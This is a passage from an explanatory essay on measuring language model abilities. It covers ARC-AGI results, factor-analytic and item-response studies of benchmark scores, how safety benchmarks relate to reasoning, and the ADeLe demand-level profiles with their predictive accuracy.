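OpenAI had already found the same effect with an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels, so its low official score was a poor measure of its ability to work out the rules of a new game. ARC Prize still reports results from both setups. It uses the standard one to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and expects a future system with general intelligence to manage without the extra help.

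*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, explains that the 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 means at least two people solved each task, at least in part, out of the nine or ten who typically tried it. Its author knows of nobody who has solved all 120 tasks in the set ARC Prize uses to score AI systems.

ARC-AGI-3 scores a system by how many actions it needs compared with about 500 members of the public who played the games. The comparison was originally with the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded lucky runs, so the organisation now uses the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. In the more generous setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. Part of the rise since March may reflect the easier baseline, but a model that couldn't complete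 the levels would score poorly under any baseline.

Scores have continued to rise. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the setup that keeps earlier reasoning. In the annual competition, where entries must run offline, the best ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and the winning ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 72.56%.

One entry shows how much of such a score can come from the software around a model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) shrank an open model to fit the permitted hardware. For the puzzles, several agents wrote and tested programs that might carry out the transformation, and another agent revised their answers. For the games, each agent kept files of the rules it had confirmed or rejected. On the public leaderboards, the system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3.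 Frieder attributes these scores to many design and training choices together, so it would be misleading to treat them as scores for the model alone.

Memorised answers can't explain success at games a system has never seen before. Practice with the format might explain some of it, since developers have been able to play the public games and build similar ones since March. Chollet himself raises this objection to tests that are known in advance. ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it doesn't show general intelligence. The games are short and closed-ended, and the same action always has the same effect, unlike most situations in which people have to learn something new.

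### What an easy mistake says about ability

People also get easy questions wrong. On the seeds included in Humanity's First Exam, a single person working without tools was right 90.8% of the time, while the top five models were right about 97% of the time across all the prompts. People were not tested on the variants or given the same prompt several times, so there is no human figure comparable to the models' 85.8%.

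Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks because they lack the underlying capability. Their evidence is family pass@4, which is 100% for 11 of the 12 best models. But this measure requires only one right answer in 16 tries. Someone guessing blindly among four options would get at least one right 99% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁶), and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 98.8% although nearly a third of its answers were wrong. The prompts that a model failed on every run count against the conclusion, because they provide no evidence that the model could do better. If an ability is what a system can do reliably, as in Burden's maze example, occasional success isn't enough to show it either.

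How much a failure should lower our opinion of a model depends on which other failures tend to accompany it. We would doubt the logic of a person who couldn't count the mugs in a photograph, because people find counting easier than logic. But across 19 types of task in Humanity's First Exam, models tended to do worse where people did better, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found counting objects easy, which was among the models' weakest tasks. A miscount is therefore a good reason not to rely on a model to count things in photographs, but very weak evidence of how well it reasons.

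## What statistics across many models reveal about abilities

A miscount would be better evidence of poor reasoning if models that count badly also tended to reason badly. To find out whether they do, researchers need the scores of many models on many tests. Psychologists have compared people in this way since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explains this. Researchers now apply the same statistics to language models to find out how many abilities explain their scores.

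### From correlated scores to shared causes

Here are invented scores, in per cent, for five models on four tests:

| Model | School mathematics | Advanced mathematics | European history | US history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| B | 25 | 30 | 65 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| D | 60 | 55 | 80 | 85 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 75 | 80 |

Models that score low on one test mostly score low on the others, which suggests that the scores have some cause in common. But a single cause can't explain all the scores, because model B scores lower than model C on both mathematics tests and higher on both history tests, and the same is true of D compared with E. Something must help more with history than with mathematics.

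Factor analysis puts numbers on such patterns. It treats each score as a mixture of unobserved shared causes, called factors, and a remainder peculiar to the test. A test's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. If the tests share only one factor, the loadings fix every correlation:

r_ij = λ_i · λ_j

where r_ij is the correlation between tests i and j, and λ_i and λ_j are their loadings.

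*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports correlations between four tests across 591 models. A set of advanced mathematics questions, covering algebra, statistics and econometrics, correlates at 0.80 with both GSM8K and MMLU's European history questions, and those two tests correlate with each other at 0.68. If a single common factor explains these correlations, each should equal the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor. Loadings of 0.97 for advanced mathematics and 0.825 for each of the other two tests reproduce all three figures. US history correlates with advanced mathematics at 0.78, which implies a loading of 0.78 / 0.97, or about 0.80. The predicted correlation between US history and GSM8K is then 0.66, close to the actual 0.67. The predicted correlation between the two history tests is also 0.66, but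 the actual figure is 0.97.

The history tests therefore share something besides the common factor. It could be knowledge of history or skill with long passages, since both tests require both, and we can't tell which from the correlations. Researchers name a factor by looking at the tests that load on it, so the name is partly a judgement. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, here 94% for advanced mathematics and 68% for GSM8K. Studies report the average of these shares over all tests as the "variance explained".

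### The search for a general factor

Among people, scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation. Language models' scores correlated more strongly.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, did the first such analysis, using results from HELM. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), which suggests that the two are different abilities. The sample had only 29 models, 17 of them from OpenAI and Cohere. The three factors also reproduced the observed correlations poorly, scoring 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is best and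 researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second analysis with a method better suited to small samples gave much the same factors.

Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and removed those that looked like near-copies, leaving 591. They expected to find four abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but a statistical model with those four produced impossible values, and one with a single factor also fitted badly. The version that worked had a general factor behind all 12 tests, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests, such as the two history tests. Later analyses, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), also found one large factor.

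| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general, one narrower | 66% by the general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Krakauer used principal component analysis, a related method that doesn't account for measurement error and so tends to give higher figures. Nine of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's data consist of MMLU questions, and their shared format probably strengthened the general factor. Ilić and Gignac call this factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models have already learned.

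### Does the general factor stand for size?

Larger models do better on most tests, so a factor common to all tests might just reflect model size. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Ryan Kearns tests this possibility in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks share. The logarithm of model size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that both this factor and Ilić and Gignac's general factor are proxies for size.

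Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two layers:

ability_k = w_k · log n + u_k

score_i = Σ L_ik · ability_k + e_i

In the first line, n is the number of parameters, w_k is how much ability k rises with log size, and u_k is the part of ability k that size doesn't explain, so two models of the same size can differ in ability. In the second line, the sum runs over the abilities, L_ik is the loading of subtask i on ability k, and e_i covers errors specific to the subtask, such as those caused by a confusing prompt. The second line uses scores on a stretched scale because accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as it rises from the level of guessing towards 100%.

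This model has a CFI of 0.978, well above the usual threshold. It has three sizeable factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, rather than one dominant factor. Including size improves the model's score on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better), but slightly reduces the CFI, from 0.984 to 0.978.

The evidence that the general factor is only model size is weaker than Kearns suggests. The analysis without size also has no dominant factor, and its three largest factors have shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size made almost no difference, so the stretched scale must have broken up the dominant factor. A general ability could also remain as a correlation between the smaller factors. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64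 to 0.48, which is about the level found among people.

Kearns also tried to predict models' scores on each subtask from abilities derived from the other 18. Kearns used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the held-out subtask to learn how scores on it depend on those abilities, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%.

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
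| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model's lead over principal components could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask. But the structured model did better than model size alone on all 19 subtasks. So scores on other tests provide a good deal of information about a model that its size does not.

### Ability and difficulty from single answers

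Factor analysis usually starts from test totals. Item response theory starts from the right and wrong answers to single items. Its two-parameter formula is

P(X_ij = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

The left side is the probability that model i answers item j correctly. θ_i is the model's ability and b_j is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination a_j measures how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%, of correctly answering an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5. For a model with ability −1, the probability is 18%. If the discrimination were 0.5, the probabilities would be 62% and 38%, so a right answer would be weaker evidence of which model was stronger. A three-parameter version adds a chance of guessing correctly.

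A computer searches for the values of a, b and θ that best fit the whole table of answers. The ability scale has no natural zero, so researchers commonly set zero at the average of the models tested, though some other ability scales don't depend on other models. The method can expose weak questions, such as those with low discrimination. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applied a version of it to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, found various shortcomings, and assembled smaller benchmarks that agreed better with human preferences.

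The basic method assumes that, among models of equal ability, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Two questions about the same passage can violate this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage will probably fail both. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found such dependence when they analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Dependent items make an ability estimate look more precise than it is, because the method treats them as separate pieces of evidence.

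### What safety tests measure

Item response theory can also handle several abilities at once. Each model then has a θ for each ability, and each item has a discrimination for each. Success on an item with high discrimination for the first ability and almost none for the second depends mainly on the first.

In September 2026, the Allen Institute for AI's *BenchMIRT* applied this method to 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten of safety. The program had no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which matched safety and general reasoning, and found them again every time the analysis was repeated.

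Most benchmarks grouped as expected, but BBQ, the test of social bias, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. Burnell and colleagues had already found in 2023 that BBQ belonged to their reasoning factor, and Desai and colleagues found that its scores were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. Because three samples of models gave similar results, a low BBQ score is poor evidence of prejudice unless the evaluator rules out bad reasoning.

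WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, and a model gets credit for refusing or failing to supply it. Models that reasoned better got lower scores, so a weak model can look safe on WMDP because it doesn't know the answers. WildJailbreak mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that a model should not refuse. Success on the harmful requests correlated with safety, while success on the harmless ones correlated with reasoning, so an average over both is hard to interpret.

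HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, also includes requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. The copyright requests were much less closely tied to safety than its other questions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) likewise rejects the idea that a single factor lies behind HarmBench, though its exploratory analysis doesn't identify the additional factors.

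An analysis can only find abilities that its tests require, so models may have more abilities than the two dimensions found using Ai2's reasoning and safety benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues likewise note that their three factors might have looked different if the tasks had included writing poems or novels.

### Items that behave differently across groups

An item shows differential item functioning when test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Checking for this tests measurement invariance one item at a time.

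Identical total scores can hide differences in which questions are difficult. In *Psychometric Alignment*, He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) shuffled each pupil's right and wrong answers among the questions of a mathematics dataset. Every pupil kept the same total, but the question difficulties estimated before and after shuffling had a correlation of only 0.07.

He-Yueya and colleagues used simulated test-takers to check whether a gap in ability alone could produce a mismatch like the one Li and colleagues found. When the items worked alike in both groups, the item difficulties estimated from each group correlated above 0.9, even if one group was a standard deviation weaker on average. When 10 of the 50 items worked differently, the correlation fell to about 0.8. The team then compared language models with 150 pupils, mostly aged 11 or 12, on 50 real questions and found that the item difficulties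 for the models differed substantially from those for the pupils. A moderate gap in ability would not explain that difference, though a very large one still might. Smaller models tended to resemble people more closely than larger ones did, whereas Säuberli and colleagues found no clear effect of size.

Translation has a similar effect among models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports that about a third of MMLU items and half of MGSM items shifted in difficulty relative to other items when the language changed. To avoid counting a language's overall difficulty as a shift, the researchers aligned the scales using the items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. The share of shifted MMLU items ranged from 21% to 69% and was highest in Swahili. Among the shifted items on both tests, the chance of a right answer changed by about 38 percentage points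 on average.

Rankings of models were more stable across languages than the difficulty of single items. The researchers picked half the items of a test by their difficulty in one language and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking on the full test in another language. The typical correlation was 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for MMLU, probably because items that became harder and items that became easier partly cancelled out. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for leading models.

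Buyers might care more about whether test items favour one company's models, but there are hardly enough models to find out. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* screened HarmBench for such items using 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and cautions that samples this small may not give reliable estimates for each group.

### Whether one broad exam can stand in for the rest

Even if one factor accounts for most of the variation in scores, a broad exam is a useful but imperfect proxy for a model's ability. Ilić and Gignac's tests correlated at 0.73 on average. If scores follow a bell curve, then of two models picked at random, the one that does better on one such test also does better on another about 76% of the time.

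Some exams are also poorer proxies for abilities than others. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, MMLU loaded on both comprehension and reasoning, while the LSAT questions loaded only on reasoning, at 0.46. The second analysis did not assign the LSAT questions to any factor.

Test scores can correlate even if there is no general ability behind them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills and each test draws equally on 60 of them. Two tests chosen at random will share 36 skills on average, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this kind of objection to Spearman's theory in 1916. Krakauer therefore distinguishes a statistical general factor, which summarises correlations, from a causal one, a single capacity that produces them. The studies of language models have established only the statistical factor.

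Shared training data could also produce the general factor. A developer who trains on more of the web adds history and mathematics at the same time, so scores on both rise even if nothing in the model connects them. General progress has the same effect, because older models are worse at nearly everything. In Krakauer's sample, release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on each test. Removing this trend reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Release date therefore explains part of the general factor but far from all of it, at least in this sample of 19 models.

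The cause of the correlation matters little for ranking a mixed list of models, but it does matter when a developer raises an exam score by other means. Practice with multiple-choice questions raised MMLU scores this way in experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. An exam score that worked as a proxy among models without such practice can therefore overrate a model that has had it.

### Why the factors change with the set of models

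Factors describe differences between models, so they depend on which models are in the sample. Krakauer analysed the same four tests across different groups of models. The first component explained 93% of the variation among all 22 models with complete scores. It explained 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer sees signs of growing specialisation as models trained to reason at length appeared, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it.

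A drop like this can also happen without any change in what the tests measure. For example, two tests might correlate at 0.73 across a wide range of models. Among models whose scores on the first test have only a quarter of the original spread, the correlation would fall to about 0.26, if the relation between the tests is otherwise the same. Of two such models, the one with the higher score on the first test would score higher on the second only 58% of the time. An exam can therefore separate weak models from strong ones across the whole market but be of little use to a buyer choosing among the best ones.

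Near-copies also distort the factors. If a sample contains hundreds of adaptations of one model that happens to be good at mathematics, the contrast between that family and all the others can look like a mathematical ability. Kearns kept nearly every model on the leaderboard. Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of theirs, though they got very similar results from two larger selections. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) chose 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more, which catches copies even when their names differ.

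## Ability profiles built from the demands of each question

An ability computed from the scores of many models can change when evaluators add new models to the sample. They can avoid this by rating how much of each ability a question requires, then looking for the level at which a particular model begins to fail. Burden's mazes work this way, because the size of a maze does not depend on which model is tested in it.

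In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) built ability profiles of language models with a set of tests called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). ADeLe contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Each item is rated on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A rating, or demand level, runs from 0, if the item doesn't require the ability at all, to 5 or more. The researchers use a model's right and wrong answers to work out its level on each scale, and these 18 levels form its ability profile.

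### Where the 18 scales come from

Earlier work of this kind studied much simpler systems. *Not a Number* (Burnell and colleagues, 2022) re-examined a competition based on tests of animal cognition and found that programs with the same average score could fail in very different situations. Burden and colleagues later estimated navigation and visual abilities from the features of each test. Such studies stayed small because experts had to choose the features and rate the tests themselves.

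ADeLe's list of abilities is based on a taxonomy of 14 that Hernández-Orallo and a co-author drew up in 2019 from research on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. Another team then wrote a rubric for recording whether a task needed each ability, but not how much. Zhou and colleagues adapted seven of the abilities, leaving out those that don't apply to text, such as auditory processing. They split some of the seven, making 11 scales, and added five for knowledge and two for other sources of difficulty.

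| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Attention and language | Attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression |
| Learning and reasoning | Learning and abstraction, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | Identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows |
| Other minds | Social cognition |
| Knowledge | Everyday life, applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities |
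| Other difficulty | Atypicality, volume |

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, stays closer to human psychology. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human abilities, and weights them equally in a total score that compares a system with a well-educated adult. The comparison is easy to understand, but the theory is based on correlations between people's test results, and models may not show the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues consider some of the human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, not very informative about machines. Their profile also has no total score, so a high level of knowledge can't make up for a low level of logic.

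### How a language model rates the questions

The rubric for each scale describes the ability and each level, with three example questions per level. GPT-4o read the rubric and an item, reasoned step by step and gave the item a whole-number rating from 0 to 5. It rated every item on every scale, for a total of 289,944 ratings. In the March preprint of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a puzzle that begins "if all A are B, some B are C", which might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for social cognition.

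To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated about 50 items on each scale and then settled their differences through the Delphi method, a structured discussion procedure. Agreement was measured on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good. Agreement among the five people averaged 0.83 before the discussion, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings averaged 0.86. GPT-4o still made some bad mistakes, such as giving a biology question about the results of fertilization a 4 for knowledge of applied sciences when the people had agreed on 0.

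GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so its ratings might reflect what it found hard. Ratings by DeepSeek-V3 somewhat reduce this concern, because they predicted which questions GPT-4o would get right almost as well as its own ratings did. Ratings by a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, predicted success somewhat less well. The choice of rater therefore seems to matter little as long as the rater is fairly capable, though capable models could still share a misunderstanding. GPT-4o also gave nearly the same ratings when the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 questions. *Beyond Scores* (2026) describes a similar procedure with more human involvement, in which a language model proposes which abilities each question tests and subject experts step in at critical stages.

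The meaning of the levels is less secure than the agreement about them. Zhou and colleagues relate level l to a sample of 10^l people that has more than a 95% chance of including someone who can answer. If p is the share of people who can answer, the boundary is where

1 − (1 − p)^(10^l) = 0.95

This gives a share of 26% at level 1, 3% at level 2, 0.3% at level 3 and 0.03% at level 4. But the preprint also suggests level 4 in social cognition for the Sally-Anne test, in which someone moves a marble while Sally is away and the test-taker must say where she will look for it. Most children can answer this by about age five. The written rubrics therefore can't follow the formula exactly, and it's safer to read the levels as an order of difficulty than as exact quantities.

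*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to tie the levels to human results. It takes questions that people have already answered in tests and estimates how the whole world's population would do on them. The adjustment is needed because people who sit a test are rarely typical of everyone, as the bar exam percentiles showed. A language model helps make the adjustment, allowing for factors such as schooling, age and how much people forget after leaving school, so the result depends partly on that model's estimates.

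### From answers to an ability level

Most items make several demands at once. To study one ability, the researchers keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. For natural science, this leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items. They plot the share that a model gets right at each demand level and fit an S-shaped curve:

P(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, P is the chance of a right answer, and s is how steeply P falls as d rises. The ability a is the demand level at which P is 50%. This resembles item response theory, but fitting the curve requires only one model's answers because the difficulty comes from the demand ratings.

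Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the natural science items right, and its measured ability was 4.3. According to the preprint, adding 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 items would lower the model's average score below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

An ability of 4.3 means that the model gets about half of the items at that level right. It gets 95% right only at a lower level, a − 2.94/s, where a is the ability and s is the slope of the curve. That level is 2.8 if the slope is 2, but 1.4 if the slope is 1. Two models with the same ability can therefore differ a great deal in what they do reliably, and a profile that reports only ability doesn't show the difference.

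In practice, Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve, which avoids negative values:

area = ln(1 + exp(s · a)) / s

For a strong model, the area under the curve of success against demand level is almost the same as a, the level at which the chance of success is 50%. For a weak model with a shallow curve, the area can be much higher than a. For example, if the chance of success is 50% at level 1 and the slope is 0.5, the area is 1.95. Describing ability as the 50% level is therefore accurate for the stronger models' profiles but can be misleading for the weakest ones.

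### Difficulty that requires no more ability

A question can become harder without requiring more of any ability. Suppose a model gets simple additions right 95% of the time. If a question contains ten such additions and counts as right only when all ten are, the model will succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), provided its errors are independent. With twenty additions, the rate falls to about 36%. ADeLe accounts for this with its volume scale, which rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need.

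*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a much-discussed paper on reasoning, tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. It found that success collapsed as the puzzles grew. A puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that makes 99.9% of its moves correctly would solve it 88% of the time with seven discs (127 moves) but only 36% of the time with ten (1,023 moves). Zhou and colleagues rated the puzzles and found that the reasoning demands stayed moderate, so they attribute the collapse mainly to volume. This undercuts the conclusion that the models couldn't reason. Volume may still matter to users as much as logic does, because long tasks require many correct steps in a row.

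The atypicality scale rates how unusual a question is and how unlikely it is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. It is meant to separate ability from familiarity, including familiarity caused by contamination. The rater judges this from the question alone, without searching any training data, so a low rating is a sign that the question may have leaked, but a high rating doesn't rule out a leak.

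Unguessability is the chance that a guess will be wrong. It is 75% for an ordinary question with four options and close to 100% for a good open question. Zhou and colleagues don't count it among the 18 demands, because it describes the question's format and has no matching ability, but they use it as a nineteenth number when they predict answers.

### What exam questions demand

Because the ratings come before any model's results, they can show what an exam is able to measure. Zhou and colleagues want a benchmark to have sensitivity, meaning that its items cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is supposed to measure, and specificity, meaning that they demand little of anything else.

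The GRE and GMAT items in ADeLe make low demands on every scale, so a high score on them can't distinguish a moderately capable model from a very capable one. This doesn't apply to the whole of either exam, because the sample is 203 mathematics questions, with none from the verbal or writing sections. The benchmark presents its 408 civil service exam questions as a test of logical reasoning, but they also make considerable demands on almost every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A model could fail them because it misread the passage or lacked some knowledge, and the score would look like a weakness in logic.

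Questions from professional subjects can demand a lot of knowledge. One asks how a student suing a university in another state should deliver the court papers. The human panel and GPT-4o both rated its demand for social science knowledge at 5, and GPT-4o answered it correctly. This result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that models in that period were strongest on subject knowledge, though a single question is weak evidence.

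In the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also rated benchmarks that people cite as evidence for or against reasoning in language models. USAMO, in the last row below, is the United States of America Mathematical Olympiad, an exam in which school students write full proofs.

| Benchmark | Typical level of reasoning demands | What else the items demand |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Low | Elementary knowledge |
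| MATH-500 | 2 to 3 | Knowledge of mathematics |
| GPQA | About 3 | Expert knowledge of science |
| OlymMATH, easy set | About 3, with some at 4 | Knowledge of mathematics, fairly long solutions |
| OlymMATH, hard set | Mostly 4 | Knowledge of mathematics, fairly long solutions |
| USAMO 2025 | 4 to 5 | Knowledge of mathematics, long and unfamiliar proofs |

A 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model, trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, scores near the maximum on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy OlymMATH set and 13.3% on the hard one. People could cite these results to claim either that the model can reason or that it cannot. An ability somewhere between the difficulty levels of the two OlymMATH sets would explain all three scores.

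GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, is harder than the full set because it requires more expert knowledge and a better sense of what one knows. It does not require stronger reasoning. A rising GPQA Diamond score is therefore better evidence of scientific knowledge than of reasoning, though model developers often present it as a reasoning result.

### What the profiles of 15 models look like

The researchers made profiles of six OpenAI models, five versions of Meta's Llama and four small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Larger models mostly had higher levels of knowledge. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1, were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information, and social cognition. Within the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model did little better than the second-largest on almost every scale.

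The result for social cognition is shaky. For the OpenAI and Llama models, the curves on this scale rest on only 343 items, 13 of them at the highest level. The *Nature* supplement lists 1,237 items for the DeepSeek models. Comparisons between families therefore reflect differences in the questions as well as in the models. The gap between o1 and GPT-4o doesn't have this problem, because both answered the same 343 items.

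All 15 models are old by now, and o1 already answered 84% of ADeLe's items correctly. Microsoft says in its summary of the study, *ADeLe*, that GPT-5 also improved on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but it gives no profile or figures for GPT-5. The later papers that use ADeLe mostly extend the method. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), for example, is about measuring propensities, or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. The published profiles are therefore good evidence of how the method works but a poor guide to the strengths of current models.

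### Predicting single answers

If abilities and demands are on the same scales, comparing them should show where a model will fail. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The four scales could be social cognition, logic, natural science and spatial reasoning. The model has more than enough of everything except logic, where it is at level 2 and the question requires level 4, so it will probably fail. If its logic improved to level 4, it would have about an even chance of success.

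The simplest method in the *Nature* supplement for turning this into a number converts the gap between ability (a) and demand (d) on each scale into a chance of success, 1 / (1 + exp(d − a)), and then averages the chances. The chances for the four scales are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. An ordinary average gives 67%, and the type of average that worked best in the researchers' tests gives 57%. Neither predicts failure, because the three high chances outweigh the low one. Multiplying the chances gives 7%, which fits the verbal explanation better, but multiplying across 18 scales would predict failure on nearly every question. The full method also includes unguessability, which this example leaves out.

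For their main results, the researchers therefore trained a separate random forest for each model. It uses an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so it can learn that a large gap in one ability is enough to cause failure.

The researchers judged the predictions by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the program gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For "familiar data", the program learned from nine-tenths of the items and predicted the rest. In the harder tests, the researchers withheld entire tasks or benchmarks from training.

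| Information used for the prediction | Familiar data | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demand levels and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of those 19 numbers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o's rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The question's text, read by a specially trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
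| The question's words as embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily. The first-row figures in the preprint and the *Nature* version differ by no more than 0.001. On familiar data, the demand levels predict no better than the specially trained Llama model. Training that model took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model it predicted, compared with four seconds for the random forest. Demand levels have an advantage on unfamiliar questions, where methods based on wording predict less accurately because the wording has changed.

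The predicted percentages were also realistic, differing from the actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar data and about four on new benchmarks. This accuracy matters to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, because AUROC only measures whether the items are in the right order.

Average results obscure the 2025 battery's weakness with reasoning models. On new benchmarks, its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. The leading models of 2026 work more like o1 than GPT-4o, so 0.71 is probably the better guide to how well the battery would do with them.

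Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. This figure is probably an AUROC, since the preprint lists AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar data. The difference matters because GPT-4o got 71% of the items right, so predicting success every time would give 71% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5.

### Are there really 18 separate abilities?

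If two scales always rise together, they may measure the same thing. In ADeLe, most pairs of scales have low or moderate correlations, but two pairs correlate above 0.8, and both include the scale for learning and abstraction. Zhou and colleagues reply that the correlations depend on which benchmarks they chose. Even when two demands usually rise together, someone could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. This is a fair defence of the distinction in principle, but a battery with few such questions can't measure the two abilities separately.

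Far fewer than 18 scales seem to be enough to predict performance almost as well as the full set. On new benchmarks, predictions from the six most useful numbers reach an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.75 from all 19. The six are unguessability and five abilities: logical reasoning, learning and abstraction, knowledge of formal sciences, identifying relevant information, and knowing what one knows. Zhou and colleagues warn against dropping the other scales, because the most useful ones differ between model families and might differ again on other benchmarks. Volume, for instance, is among the ten most useful for Llama and OpenAI models but not for DeepSeek models.

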